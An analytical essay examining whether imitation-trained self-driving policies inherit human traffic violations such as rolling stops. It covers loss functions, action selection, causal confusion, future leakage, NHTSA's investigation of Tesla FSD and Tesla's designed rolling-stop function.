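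Some apparent violations never happened. Bogdoll and colleagues traced a cluster of extremely short following distances mostly to perception errors in the Waymo data, where the detected outlines of two vehicles overlapped. Missing map data can also create false violations. Some lanes have no centre line, so the researchers gave each car the speed limit of the nearest line within ten metres. This worked in the scene they illustrate, but a car beside a road with a different limit could easily get the wrong one and appear to be speeding. The formula for a traffic rule can also be wrong. Esterle and colleagues note that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the rule, and the recordings helped them find mistakes in their own definitions.

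### What human drivers do in NAVSIM

The recorded scenes in NAVSIM include clear examples of bad human driving. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a driver in Singapore going the wrong way in the opposite lane, and one in Las Vegas turning left against the traffic light. The paper presents PaIR-Drive, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and gives these scenes as examples of what a purely imitative policy might copy.

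They also scored the human drivers with the test's second version, which adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. On the standard test scenes, the humans averaged 90.3 out of 100. Lian and colleagues then separated the scenes where the human scored below 80. In those scenes, the humans scored 70.4 for traffic-light compliance and 46.2 for lane keeping. If each scene either passes or fails on traffic lights, the human broke the rule in about three of every ten of these scenes.

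This rate applies to scenes selected for low scores, and the rate for the whole test is much lower. The published scores for driving direction allow a rough estimate. On that measure, the humans lost 0.3 points across the whole test and 3 points within the subset. Driving the wrong way reduces the total score through a multiplier, so nearly all such scenes should be in the subset, which must then make up about a tenth of the test. Traffic-light violations in three-tenths of the subset would then amount to about 3% of the test scenes. This estimate is not a rate for everyday driving, because NAVSIM favours challenging situations, and some of the violations may be errors in the map or the recorded state of the lights.

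*MORE* (2026) explains that NAVSIM's second version removes the penalty on any term that the human driver also failed. The policy then gets full marks for that term, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes. This is fair if the map is wrong, or if the human crossed a line to pass an obstruction. But a policy that copied the Las Vegas driver's left turn would get the same traffic-light score as one that waited for the signal.

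The second version still has no term for stop signs or speed limits, so a planner could score well while committing the violations that roadside studies find most often.

### What companies have not published

No company has published violation rates for the driving it trains on. The closest figure is Elluswamy's 0.5%, which he gave in conversation without specifying the sample, the location or what counted as stopping. Tesla could produce a better figure because its cars record their own speed, so no observer has to judge whether they stopped.

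Roadside rates may be a poor substitute for that count. The Federal Highway Administration warns that people may drive differently when observers or their equipment are present. Customers who know that their car records them may also be more careful than other drivers, though they may stop noticing the cameras after a few weeks. Tesla also trains only on selected clips, so even an accurate rate for all its customers' driving could differ from the rate in the training set.

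## How imitation passes a habit on

Some roadside counts show far more drivers rolling through stop signs than stopping at them. What a network learns from such drivers depends on the quantity its training minimises. The car's behaviour also depends on how its software turns the network's output into a single action, a step that can make the car always repeat a common habit or never repeat it.

### The objective and its minimiser

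Behaviour cloning usually adjusts a network's weights to minimise

E[−log π(a | o)],

where o is a recorded observation, a is the action the driver took, π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to that action, and E is the average over all recorded moments. The loss for one moment is small if the policy gave a high probability to what the driver did. It grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

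Among moments that share an observation o, let p(a | o) be the share of drivers who took action a. The average loss over those moments equals H(p) + KL(p ‖ π), where π is the policy. The entropy H(p) measures how much the drivers differed, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ π) measures the gap between the drivers and the policy, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals p. The policy with the lowest loss therefore gives each action the probability with which the drivers took it.

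With many drivers, p is a mixture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write it as a plain average over the demonstrators. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let the weights vary with the situation:

p(a | o) = Σᵢ g(i | o) pᵢ(a | o),

where pᵢ is the behaviour of driver i and g(i | o) is the probability that driver i is the one in the recording, given the observation. Somebody who commutes through a junction every day counts for more there than somebody who passed once. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, so a real network only approximates the mixture, and probably does so best in situations that the recordings contain many times.

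As in the path-based version of the objective, nothing here marks an action as illegal.

### A hundred drivers at a stop sign

Suppose that 100 recorded drivers reach a stop sign at an empty junction. Eighty roll through at 5 mph and 20 stop. (The numbers are invented, but not far from the Connecticut count.) If the policy gives a roll the probability q, its average loss is

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q),

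which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. A nearly lawful policy that rolls 1% of the time has a loss of 3.69, more than seven times as high. Rolling 99% of the time costs 0.93. Training thus penalises a policy for being more lawful than the drivers and also, less heavily here, for being less lawful.

The car still has to take one action or the other. Its software can sample an action from the learned probabilities or pick the most likely one. Engineers can instead train the network to output a single speed, using squared error as the loss. The table gives the results for the group with 80 rollers and for a more law-abiding group with 30.

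| How the car gets its action | 80 of 100 drivers roll | 30 of 100 drivers roll |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the learned probabilities | Rolls 80% of the time | Rolls 30% of the time |
| Picks the likeliest action | Always rolls | Never rolls |
| Outputs one speed, trained on squared error | Passes at 4 mph | Passes at 1.5 mph |

Only the sampling policy reproduces the drivers' violation rate. A policy that picks the most likely action rolls through stop signs if more than half of the drivers do, and stops if fewer than half do. Reducing the share of drivers who roll through from 80% to 60% would therefore not change the car's behaviour, but reducing it from 55% to 45% would end the habit.

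Under squared error, the best single speed v minimises 0.8(v − 5)² + 0.2v², which gives 4 mph, although none of the hundred drivers crossed the line at that speed. Squared error is the same objective with the added assumption that drivers' actions scatter around one value in a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption is reasonable for steering round a gentle bend, and NVIDIA's 2016 network, which output a single steering angle, used this loss. At a stop sign, some drivers stop and others roll through, so the network outputs a speed in between.

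With 30 rollers, the compromise is still a violation, although 70% of the drivers obeyed the law. The car's speed is 5 mph times the share of rollers, which is 1.5 mph here, so it stops completely only if every driver did. An observer at the roadside might well record 1.5 mph as a full stop. If engineers penalise the absolute error instead of the squared error, the best output is the median driver's speed, which is 5 mph with 80 rollers and zero with 30.

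Squared error also penalizes errors of the same size equally, whichever direction they go. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A planned path that overshoots the human's may hit the car ahead, while one that falls short by the same distance is usually safe, but both receive the same penalty. Similarly, if the recorded driver rolls through the stop sign at 5 mph, a policy that stops is penalized as much as one that goes through at 10 mph.

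Adding more recordings of the same kind does not prevent averaging, because the best compromise stays the same, and it may even worsen the results. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), nearly every method performed worse as the researchers increased the number of human demonstrations to two, four and eight times the original. They suspect that people had steered round the same obstacles in different ways, and that the algorithms could not reconcile them. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes a policy that broke a constraint because it blended two demonstrated behaviours. Another method satisfied the constraint by keeping the two behaviours separate.

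Current systems use more than one of these designs. Shang and colleagues' planner has a fixed set of candidate paths, which they obtained by clustering recorded human driving. It gives each path a probability and follows the most likely one. Tesla has not published how FSD turns the network's output into an action. Elluswamy describes the output as tokens, which would suit a choice among separate options better than a single averaged number, but that one word is not enough to infer the design.

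### Why rare mistakes disappear and common ones stay

Sampling and picking the most likely action are two ends of a scale set by a number called the temperature, τ. Before sampling, software can raise every probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the policy samples from the probabilities it learned. At τ = 0.5, an 80% chance of rolling becomes 94%, and a 30% chance becomes 16%. As τ approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely action approaches 100%.

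Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a low temperature can make a network outperform all its demonstrators, a result they call transcendence. Under their assumptions, a policy that samples at temperature τ = 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. At a low temperature, the policy in effect takes a majority vote among the demonstrators, so if each makes different mistakes, the others outvote every mistake.

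They tested this with chess by training networks of 50 million parameters on online games from players rated below a chosen ceiling, then measuring the networks' strength against a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Much of the improvement came from relatively few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the researchers' explanation that a weak player often plays reasonably until making one blunder that most other players would have avoided.

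Some bad driving is an occasional lapse, such as missing a red light while looking at a phone. Most drivers at that light wait, so a policy that picks the most likely action will wait too, even though its training set includes the violation. In principle, the policy could break the law less often than any of the drivers it copied, if each of them lapses occasionally and no two lapse in the same place. This is a real advantage of imitation, and it means that cars won't necessarily copy "everything people do wrong".

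The vote protects against mistakes only while they are in the minority. The chess network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in these players' moves and think this is probably why.

Abreu and colleagues studied the same effect with simulated experts who wrote about the facts of a fictional world and each had different false beliefs. A network trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The correct answer could be the most common one with only 20% of the experts behind it because the other 80% were scattered over many different errors. At the stop sign, 20% of drivers are also right, but the other 80% all do the same wrong thing, so the most common action is the wrong one. Abreu and colleagues caution that people who lack expertise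 often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote is not always reliable.

Real drivers don't all roll at 5 mph. Suppose the network chooses among narrow bands of speed, and the 80 drivers who rolled are spread evenly over eight of them. Each of those bands has ten drivers, while the 20 who stopped share one band, so the most likely action is a full stop. With wide enough bands, rolling becomes the most likely action again. Whether a majority habit survives can therefore depend on how finely engineers divided up the possible actions, which they may have done without considering stop signs.

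Automatic cleaning of the data is unlikely to help, since methods for removing bad demonstrations often define "bad" as unusual. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) assume that at least half of the samples are normal. They score each sample by how isolated it is from similar ones, label the less isolated half as clean, and alter the rest to fit. The 80 drivers who rolled through would not look isolated, because they all did much the same thing. The 20 who stopped might not look isolated either, since they resemble one another, but the procedure would not single out the 80 as bad. An older method that Chen and colleagues describe gives more weight to whatever the main group of demonstrators did, which would strengthen the habit. These methods suit the faults researchers designed them for, such as sensor noise and jittery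 controls.

### Mobileye's argument

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has made the best-known version of this objection to end-to-end driving. Its chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, presented it at a company event in 2024, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They argue that an end-to-end system maximises the probability of the path a human would take, given the video so far, and therefore favours "common & incorrect" conduct over "rare & correct" conduct. They call this the alignment problem of autonomous vehicles. Their first example is the stop sign, where rolling stops are common and full stops, though correct, are rare.

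The argument holds for the stop sign, except that the training objective itself favours neither action. A policy that minimises it still gives the full stop a probability of 20%. The car never makes a full stop because it always picks the most likely action. If it sampled from the policy instead, it would make a full stop one time in five, although no engineer would want a car to decide this at random.

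The other two examples on the same slide, rude drivers who cut into a queue and reckless drivers, are less convincing. Most drivers are not reckless, at least not in the same place and in the same way, so recklessness is usually both rare and incorrect, and picking the likeliest action should suppress it. Whether that also suppresses queue-jumping depends on how many drivers do it at a given exit. In 2023 the two executives had stressed a different worry in *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, that society would not tolerate a machine with human "lapses of judgement" such as failing to yield. Picking the likeliest action should remove lapses copied from human drivers, though a network can still make errors of its own.

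Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells a rival design, though that doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct. Its design combines trained networks with explicit calculations, including a set of formulas called RSS that Mobileye says separate correct from incorrect driving. But the formulas mainly cover safe distances and right of way, and it is not obvious that they would forbid a slow roll through an empty junction.

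The argument also applies only when the policy is trained on drivers' behaviour as recorded. In the May 2024 essay *Autonomous decisions*, the same two executives cite Musk's example of rolling stops and say that Tesla had to remove them from the training data. They conclude that the hand-written part of the system has moved from the driving software to the software that prepares the data, where mistakes may be harder to find.

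### Why a policy may roll only where people do

The objective compares the policy with the drivers separately for each observation, so the policy learns when people roll as well as how often. Of the New Zealand drivers, 68% stopped when there was conflicting traffic and 17% stopped when there was none. A policy that copied them and picked the likeliest action would always stop for traffic and never stop without it, so tests run only at busy junctions would find no violations. If every driver who rolled did so at 5 mph, a policy trained with squared error would pass at 1.6 mph in traffic and just over 4 mph on an empty road.

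The same holds for anything visible to the cameras that changes how people drive, such as street lighting or a blocked view. A network could even learn to stop for a visible police car without anyone intending it, if enough recordings showed drivers doing so.

But the video may not show what the driver was responding to. If a driver stops fully because a passenger has complained, or rolls through because she is late for work, the reason doesn't appear in the video. The network can only average over such reasons or model their effects as random.

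Context also affects whose driving the policy copies. In the mixture formula of Abreu and colleagues, the weights g(i | o) depend on the situation. If the people driving past schools at eight in the morning are mostly careful parents, the policy learns from them there, while on a motorway at two in the morning it learns from whoever is out at that hour. Abreu and colleagues prove for two experts that this sorting can produce a policy better than either, provided that the better expert tends to be the one who appears in a given situation. That isn't guaranteed on the road, since drivers who often take a particular short cut may know it well but may also have stopped obeying its stop signs.

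A driver's style is evidently consistent enough to copy. *HAD-Gen* (2025) learned separate policies for cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, for use in simulated traffic. The aggressive policy had the widest range of speeds, with extremes the other two never reached, and its median time gap to the vehicle ahead was under two seconds. The method inferred what each group was trying to achieve instead of simply cloning its actions, but the trained policies still reflected the differences between the groups.

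The policy's own earlier decisions shape part of its context. The stop-sign example treats the approach as a single decision, but a real policy decides many times a second, and its input usually includes the car's current speed. Once the car has slowed to 1 mph, its situation resembles recordings of drivers who were about to stop, so the policy will probably finish the stop. If the car arrives fast, the closest recordings are of drivers who mostly went through. In the American in-car recordings, speeding on the approach and failing to stop tended to go together. A policy that has learned to speed may therefore also roll through more stop signs, without any separate change in how it treats the signs.

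### Controlled tests of transfer

Most of this follows from the mathematics, but real networks don't reach the theoretical minimum. The most direct experimental evidence comes from a thesis on motorway driving, summarised on its author's personal website as *Traffic Rule Violations Simulation*. The aim was to simulate drivers who break rules in a natural way, so that engineers could test autonomous cars against them. The author took 33,079 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings and automatically checked three rules: keeping a safe distance, not braking unnecessarily and obeying the speed limit.

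The thesis compares behaviour cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from the recorded driving, and the policy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) had already applied the method to simulated highway driving. In the thesis, the recorded drivers broke the safe-distance rule in 14.7% of scenarios and the GAIL policy broke it in 44.5%, although the policy's speeds and accelerations resembled the drivers'. Behaviour cloning stayed closer to the recorded behaviour, as expected from its objective.

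The author interprets the 44.5% as the policy extending a human habit to new situations, but it could also be a fault in the policy, since one that judges gaps poorly would follow too closely whatever its demonstrators did. Policies the author trained on subsets of the data offer a partial check. When the training set contained only scenarios that complied with a given rule, the GAIL policy broke that rule less often, though it still broke the others. When the set contained only speeders, a variant of GAIL with added penalties for collisions and leaving the road sped nearly twice as often as it had after training on the full set. The choice of recordings clearly affected the violations, so the policies learned at least some of them.

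The violation rates of the behaviour-cloning policy hardly changed when the author trained it on violating scenarios alone, although in theory they should have risen. One possible reason is that a scenario counted as violating even if the driver broke the rule for only part of it, so much of what the policy copied was still lawful. Another is that the policy often drifted off the road in the longer scenarios, which lasted up to 24 seconds, so its violation rates may reflect its own errors as much as the drivers' habits. The thesis does not establish the cause, and no peer-reviewed version seems to exist.

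*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring how the share of bad demonstrations affects the learned policy. It tested methods that infer an unstated rule from demonstrations and then train a policy to collect rewards while respecting it. In one task, a simulated running robot had to stay on one side of an invisible boundary, although crossing it was the easier way to earn rewards. As the share of demonstrations that crossed the boundary rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%, the learned policies crossed it significantly more often. Some methods were much more sensitive than others, and the most robust one performed well until the share reached 80%.

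This supports the general claim that violations in the demonstrations lead to violations by the policy, but it is weaker evidence that a car would copy a rolling stop. None of the methods was behaviour cloning. The researchers also created the violations by adding random actions, so the demonstrators made scattered mistakes rather than sharing a habit. A consistent habit might well pass on more easily, because the demonstrations would have no variety for training to average out.

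Liu and colleagues also show that policies can break a limit that every demonstration obeyed. In a motorway task built from highD, all the demonstrations stayed below 40 metres per second (about 90 mph), but the policies trained on them exceeded that limit in 14% to 33% of test runs, depending on the method. An experiment on inherited habits therefore needs a comparison group trained only on lawful driving. Without one, researchers will count the policy's own errors as copied ones.

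With recorded traffic, researchers can make a similar comparison scene by scene. *DriveZero* (2026) counts a policy's red-light violations only in scenes where the recorded human obeyed the light. Before the researchers added a reward for obeying traffic lights, the rate was 3.88%. The policy can't have copied these violations from the drivers in those scenes, although it might have picked up the behaviour from other drivers at similar lights. The count leaves out the scenes in which the human ran the light, where direct copying could show.

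## Telling an inherited habit from a fault

A policy can break traffic laws that all its demonstrators obeyed, so a violation by the car does not prove an inherited habit. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned a program that never ran a red light. The program drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with access to the exact state of the simulated town. In the same town, the cloned policy had a red-light violation rate of 47% after training on ten hours of the program's driving and 27% after 100 hours. In a new town with unfamiliar weather, the rates were 64% after ten hours and 78% after 100, which was close to the 82% of an older network trained without any examples of stopping at red lights.

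Someone who saw only the 78% might wrongly conclude that the policy had learned from reckless drivers. The 3.88% red-light violation rate in *DriveZero* is even more clearly not an inherited habit, because that policy didn't imitate anyone. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning from a random start and used recorded drives only to set up the traffic and the destinations.

### Small errors that build up

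Distribution shift is the researchers' name for the problem that comma.ai set out to correct, in which a cloned policy's small errors lead to larger ones. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives the standard worst-case bound,

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + O(T²ε),

where J is the expected cost of a drive, π the policy, π\* the demonstrator, T the number of decisions and ε the policy's error rate in situations the demonstrator met. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any decision and, in the worst case, spoils every decision after it. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 1,200. Suppose the error rate is one in 10,000. If mistakes stayed isolated, the drive would contain 0.12 bad decisions on average, but if the car never recovered from a mistake, it would contain about 70.

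Real policies often recover. Kieto's small network, trained on 3.3 hours of simulated driving, drove for hours without a collision, though with no other traffic on the road. Kieto watched these runs but did not measure them systematically.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested whether a planner trained on about 60 days of human driving could recover from a bad position. The planner received a top-down drawing of the scene with the traffic lights and other cars marked, so it was not end-to-end in the sense used here. They started the simulated car off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend, in 20 variations. A policy trained only to imitate recovered in none of them. With artificially displaced paths added to the training data, it recovered in half. Policies that also had penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and put less weight on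 imitation, recovered in all 20.

Drift could easily explain why a car takes a bend too wide and crosses the centre line. It is unlikely to explain why a car waits at a red light and then drives through it, because waiting at a red light is one of the most common situations in the recordings.

### Misleading cues

A network may also rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it, an error known as causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example of training images that include the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, the brake indicator lights up. The network can predict most of the braking from the indicator alone, so it may learn to brake only when the indicator is already on.

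The same error can make a car run stop signs. ChauffeurNet's input included where the car had been over the previous eight seconds. In the recordings, a car about to stop had usually begun to slow, so a network could predict the stop by continuing the slowdown, without using the sign. But when the network drives, its own actions produce the history. If the car has not yet slowed, the history contains no slowdown to continue, and the car drives on. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network would never stop at a stop sign, even if every driver in the recordings had stopped.

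To fix this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. They then ran the final policy through 20 simulated scenarios, once with the stop sign drawn in and once without it. It behaved correctly every time, which is good evidence that it was responding to the sign.

Causal confusion can also keep a car from moving. A car that is stationary in one recorded frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so a policy that knows its own speed may learn to stay put. In the experiments of Codevilla and colleagues, the share of runs that failed in this way grew with the amount of training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) explains why, in a related design, more data would not help. If the network can reproduce part of its target by copying an input, copying is the exact solution to the imitation problem, not a symptom of too few examples. Developers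 have tried many fixes since ChauffeurNet, but the 2026 paper still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning". *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several of these fixes, including one that gives the network the predictions of a second model, which works from a single frame and so has no history to copy.

### Misread signals and unfamiliar rules

A car may misread a sign, as FSD has reportedly misread speed limits in Brussels, or fail to identify which light applies to its lane. A policy learns to interpret signs and lights only indirectly from recorded paths, because they show how the driver moved but not which signal the driver was obeying.

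In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm tried to explicitly teach a driving network to stop at red lights. The network uses a small language model to turn camera images into a planned path, and at red lights 7.3% of its paths originally overshot the stop line. The researchers trained it to output the colour of the light and the position of the line as well, and gave more weight to clips of braking and setting off. Overshoots fell only to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Identifying the light is probably not the whole difficulty, although the labels for the lights were generated automatically and contained errors. The test also only compared predicted paths with recordings, so the network never controlled a car.

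The policy may also read every sign correctly but not have learned the local rule. Tesla's launch in China is a likely example. In late February 2025, the company released driver assistance for city streets to some Chinese owners, who soon reported fines for violations such as driving in bicycle lanes. A month earlier, Musk had told investors that China did not let Tesla send training video abroad and that the US government did not let it train in China. He said Tesla had therefore added publicly available internet video of Chinese streets to its training and also used a simulator. He named bus lanes, some of which are closed to cars only at certain hours, as one of the biggest challenges.

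These fines are poor evidence that the cars had copied Chinese drivers. By Musk's account, Tesla could not train on recordings from its Chinese customers, and he did not say whether the network learned how to drive from the internet video or only what Chinese streets and signs look like. The cars could have learned some of the violations from lawful American driving. California, for example, requires a driver who is turning right across a bicycle lane to move into that lane first. A car that did the same in China would be copying people who had obeyed the law where they drove. The violation would therefore be a fault rather than an inherited habit, and removing lawbreakers from the training set would not correct it.

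According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), Tesla stores Chinese road data at a data centre in Shanghai. In September 2026 the company was testing version 14.2 with employees but had not opened the full system to ordinary owners.

### Future leakage at red lights

A path label can make lawful driving look like running a red light. Suppose a camera frame is recorded while a driver waits at a red light. The light turns green one second later, and she sets off a second after that. The label for the frame is her path over the three seconds after it, so it ends with the car moving forward, while the image shows only a red light. Training then rewards the network for planning to move on red. Chang, Kim and colleagues, in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this future leakage, because the label contains information not available at the time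 of the frame.

The size of the effect depends on what else the network can see. Suppose drivers wait 30 seconds at each red light, react one second after it turns green and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A three-second label contains movement only if its frame comes from the last two seconds of red. A network that minimises squared error and cannot distinguish those frames from the rest will put the car about 9 centimetres ahead after three seconds, which hardly matters. But other signs, such as cross traffic coming to a stop, often show that a red light is about to end. If the network uses them to identify the last two seconds, the average distance it predicts for those frames rises to 1.3 metres, and it plans a start while its own light is still red.

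Whether the car sets off depends on how it uses the plan. In this example, the first second of every label shows a stationary car, because no driver moved until a second after green. A car that followed only the first fraction of a second of each plan before planning again would keep waiting, but one that set its speed from points further along the path might start early. Elluswamy describes Tesla's network as outputting the next steering and acceleration, which suggests that FSD is less exposed to leakage. FSD could still learn to start early from drivers who moved off before green, but that would be an inherited habit.

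Chang and colleagues found that a policy driving in a simulator of Korean roads sometimes wavered or tried to accelerate while the light was red. They searched the training data, 2.6 million simulated frames, for moments when the light turned green or a stationary car set off. For a fixed interval before each of these moments, they changed the labels to full braking and no movement. The average driving score over ten scenarios rose from 73.0 to 87.2 out of 100.

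That score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and the researchers do not count red-light violations separately. The score rose more on the roundabout and motorway scenarios than on the three that tested whether the car obeyed traffic lights. Relabelling clearly helped, but the scores do not show how many red-light violations it prevented.

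Giving rare manoeuvres more weight could make leakage worse. Sudhakar and colleagues gave extra weight to frames where the car is stopped and about to accelerate, including those just before a light turns green. Overshoots still fell slightly in their combined system, so any harm from this weighting was smaller than the benefit of their other changes.

### NHTSA's investigation of red-light and lane violations

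On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The opening notice, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. It does not give the software version or date of each incident. The investigation also includes FSD (Beta), the name Tesla used before and during the change to version 12, so some of the cars may have been running hand-written driving code.

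Six of the crash reports describe a Tesla entering a junction on a red light, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that a car did not stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully, or did not detect and display the light correctly.

At least some of the cars came to a complete stop before entering the intersection on red. An inherited habit is an unlikely cause, because few people wait at a red light and then drive straight through it. Many do stop and then turn right, which is legal on red in most of the United States, so Tesla's recordings must contain plenty of cars that start moving while the light is red. A policy that confused turning right with going straight would run the light even if it had learned only from drivers who obeyed the law.

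Future leakage could also produce a stop followed by an early start. Such starts should happen at many junctions, mostly in the last seconds before green. NHTSA's notice does not state how long the lights stayed red after the cars moved. The cluster of incidents in Joppa, Maryland, fits a misread signal better. NHTSA understood that Tesla had already acted to fix the problem there, but the notice does not state what the company changed. Sina reports that investigators inferred from the full stops that the error might lie in the system's decisions rather than in its detection of the light, but the notice does not include that conclusion.

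Another 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road the wrong way. Drift or misread markings could explain most of these. Six more complaints, four crash reports and one media report describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. These are probably the best candidates for an inherited habit in the investigation, since people in the wrong lane often do the same. But a late correction to the car's route could also cause this.

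By December the total had reached 80 reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Several reports can describe the same incident, so there may have been fewer than 80 incidents. The letter also adds violations at railway crossings to the alleged defect.

NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that outsiders lack. For each crash, the company must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was right, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Tesla must also state the FSD version for every incident.

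In January 2026, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations. It expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions and said it would need a further extension to answer them. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February. According to Sina, on 2 September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. Electrek explains that the FSD investigation NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 is a separate one about poor visibility.

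### The fatal crash in Buena Vista

On 6 July 2025, a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, an 82-year-old man, died. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Tesla marked the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in the report, but the public record does not settle whether this was FSD or the simpler Autopilot.

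Whether the crash is relevant to inherited habits depends on this distinction. Basic Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but Tesla did not design it to stop at stop signs. If the driver was using Autopilot, the car drove past the sign because stopping was the driver's job. According to Sina, Autopilot was engaged when a Tesla ran a stop sign in an earlier fatal crash, and a Miami jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over that crash in August 2025.

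If the driver was using FSD, the version would matter, and so would the car's speed at the line. A slow roll would resemble what many drivers do, whereas passing the sign at full speed would suggest that the car had missed it. A driver can also override the system with the accelerator. Until Tesla or the police release the details, the crash is not evidence that FSD copied human drivers. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that an ongoing investigation has identified three more fatal crashes for which the redacted federal records also do not establish which system was driving.

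### Tests that would separate the causes

An inherited habit and a fault can look the same to a bystander, but changes to the training data and the scene should affect them differently. The table lists the results to expect if the behaviour has a single cause.

| Cause | Drivers in matching recordings | After retraining without the violating clips | What the car perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited habit | Often commit the violation | Violations fall sharply | Sign or light read correctly |
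| Drift | May all obey | Little change | Signs correct, car out of position |
| Misleading cue | May all obey | Little change | Usually correct |
| Misread sign or light | May all obey | Little change | Wrong |
| Future leakage | May all obey | Little change unless the labels are corrected | Light correctly read as red |

Engineers should compare the policy with the drivers in its training set, at the same junctions and in similar traffic. Comparing overall rates isn't enough, because a policy that picks the most likely action can turn something drivers do 80% of the time into something it does every time. A better sign of inheritance is that the car rolls through the stop signs where most of those drivers rolled and stops at the others. Measuring rare violations takes a lot of driving. If a car encounters 300 red lights without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high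 as about 1%.

Engineers can also change only one feature of a scene, as Bansal and colleagues did when they removed the stop sign. A car with an inherited habit should roll past a clearly visible sign on an empty road but stop when there is cross traffic, as people tend to. If the car misreads signs, it should do worse when the sign is partly hidden, with or without traffic. To look for a misleading cue, engineers can give the network a false history of slowing down without changing the current image. If the car then stops at a sign it would otherwise run, it was relying on the history. Tesla could run such tests in its simulator, but it should repeat some of them on a track because the simulator learned from the same recordings as the policy.

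The most direct test is to retrain the policy on several training sets with the same junctions and the same number of clips, in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the drivers roll through stop signs. If the car inherits the habit, its violations should increase with that share, perhaps with a sudden jump near 50%. Any violations that remain at 0% must have another cause.

Each training set needs several training runs, because chance alone can change how a policy drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model twelve times with different random seeds and found that its success rate in traffic could vary by up to 42%. In another comparison, two models differed only in their seed, and one braked less readily and hit other vehicles more often. With one run per training set, engineers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the human drivers.

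After a crash, the car's own record is the quickest check. If it shows a green light when the light was red, the car misread the signal. If it shows a red light and a planned path through the junction, a simple misreading is unlikely, but an inherited habit, a misleading cue or leakage remains possible. Even a correct record needs some caution, because the network outputs the state of the light separately from its path.

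## Rolling stops

Rolling through stop signs is the usual example of a habit that a car might learn from people. But Tesla's cars first did it because engineers had programmed them to. The two recalls that followed are not evidence about imitation, though they can look like it.

### The function Tesla designed

Tesla introduced the function on 20 October 2020, in firmware 2020.40.4.10, for the limited group of owners then testing FSD Beta. The company set out how it worked in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form on which a carmaker reports a defect. The car could pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions held:

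- the owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign;
- it was already travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

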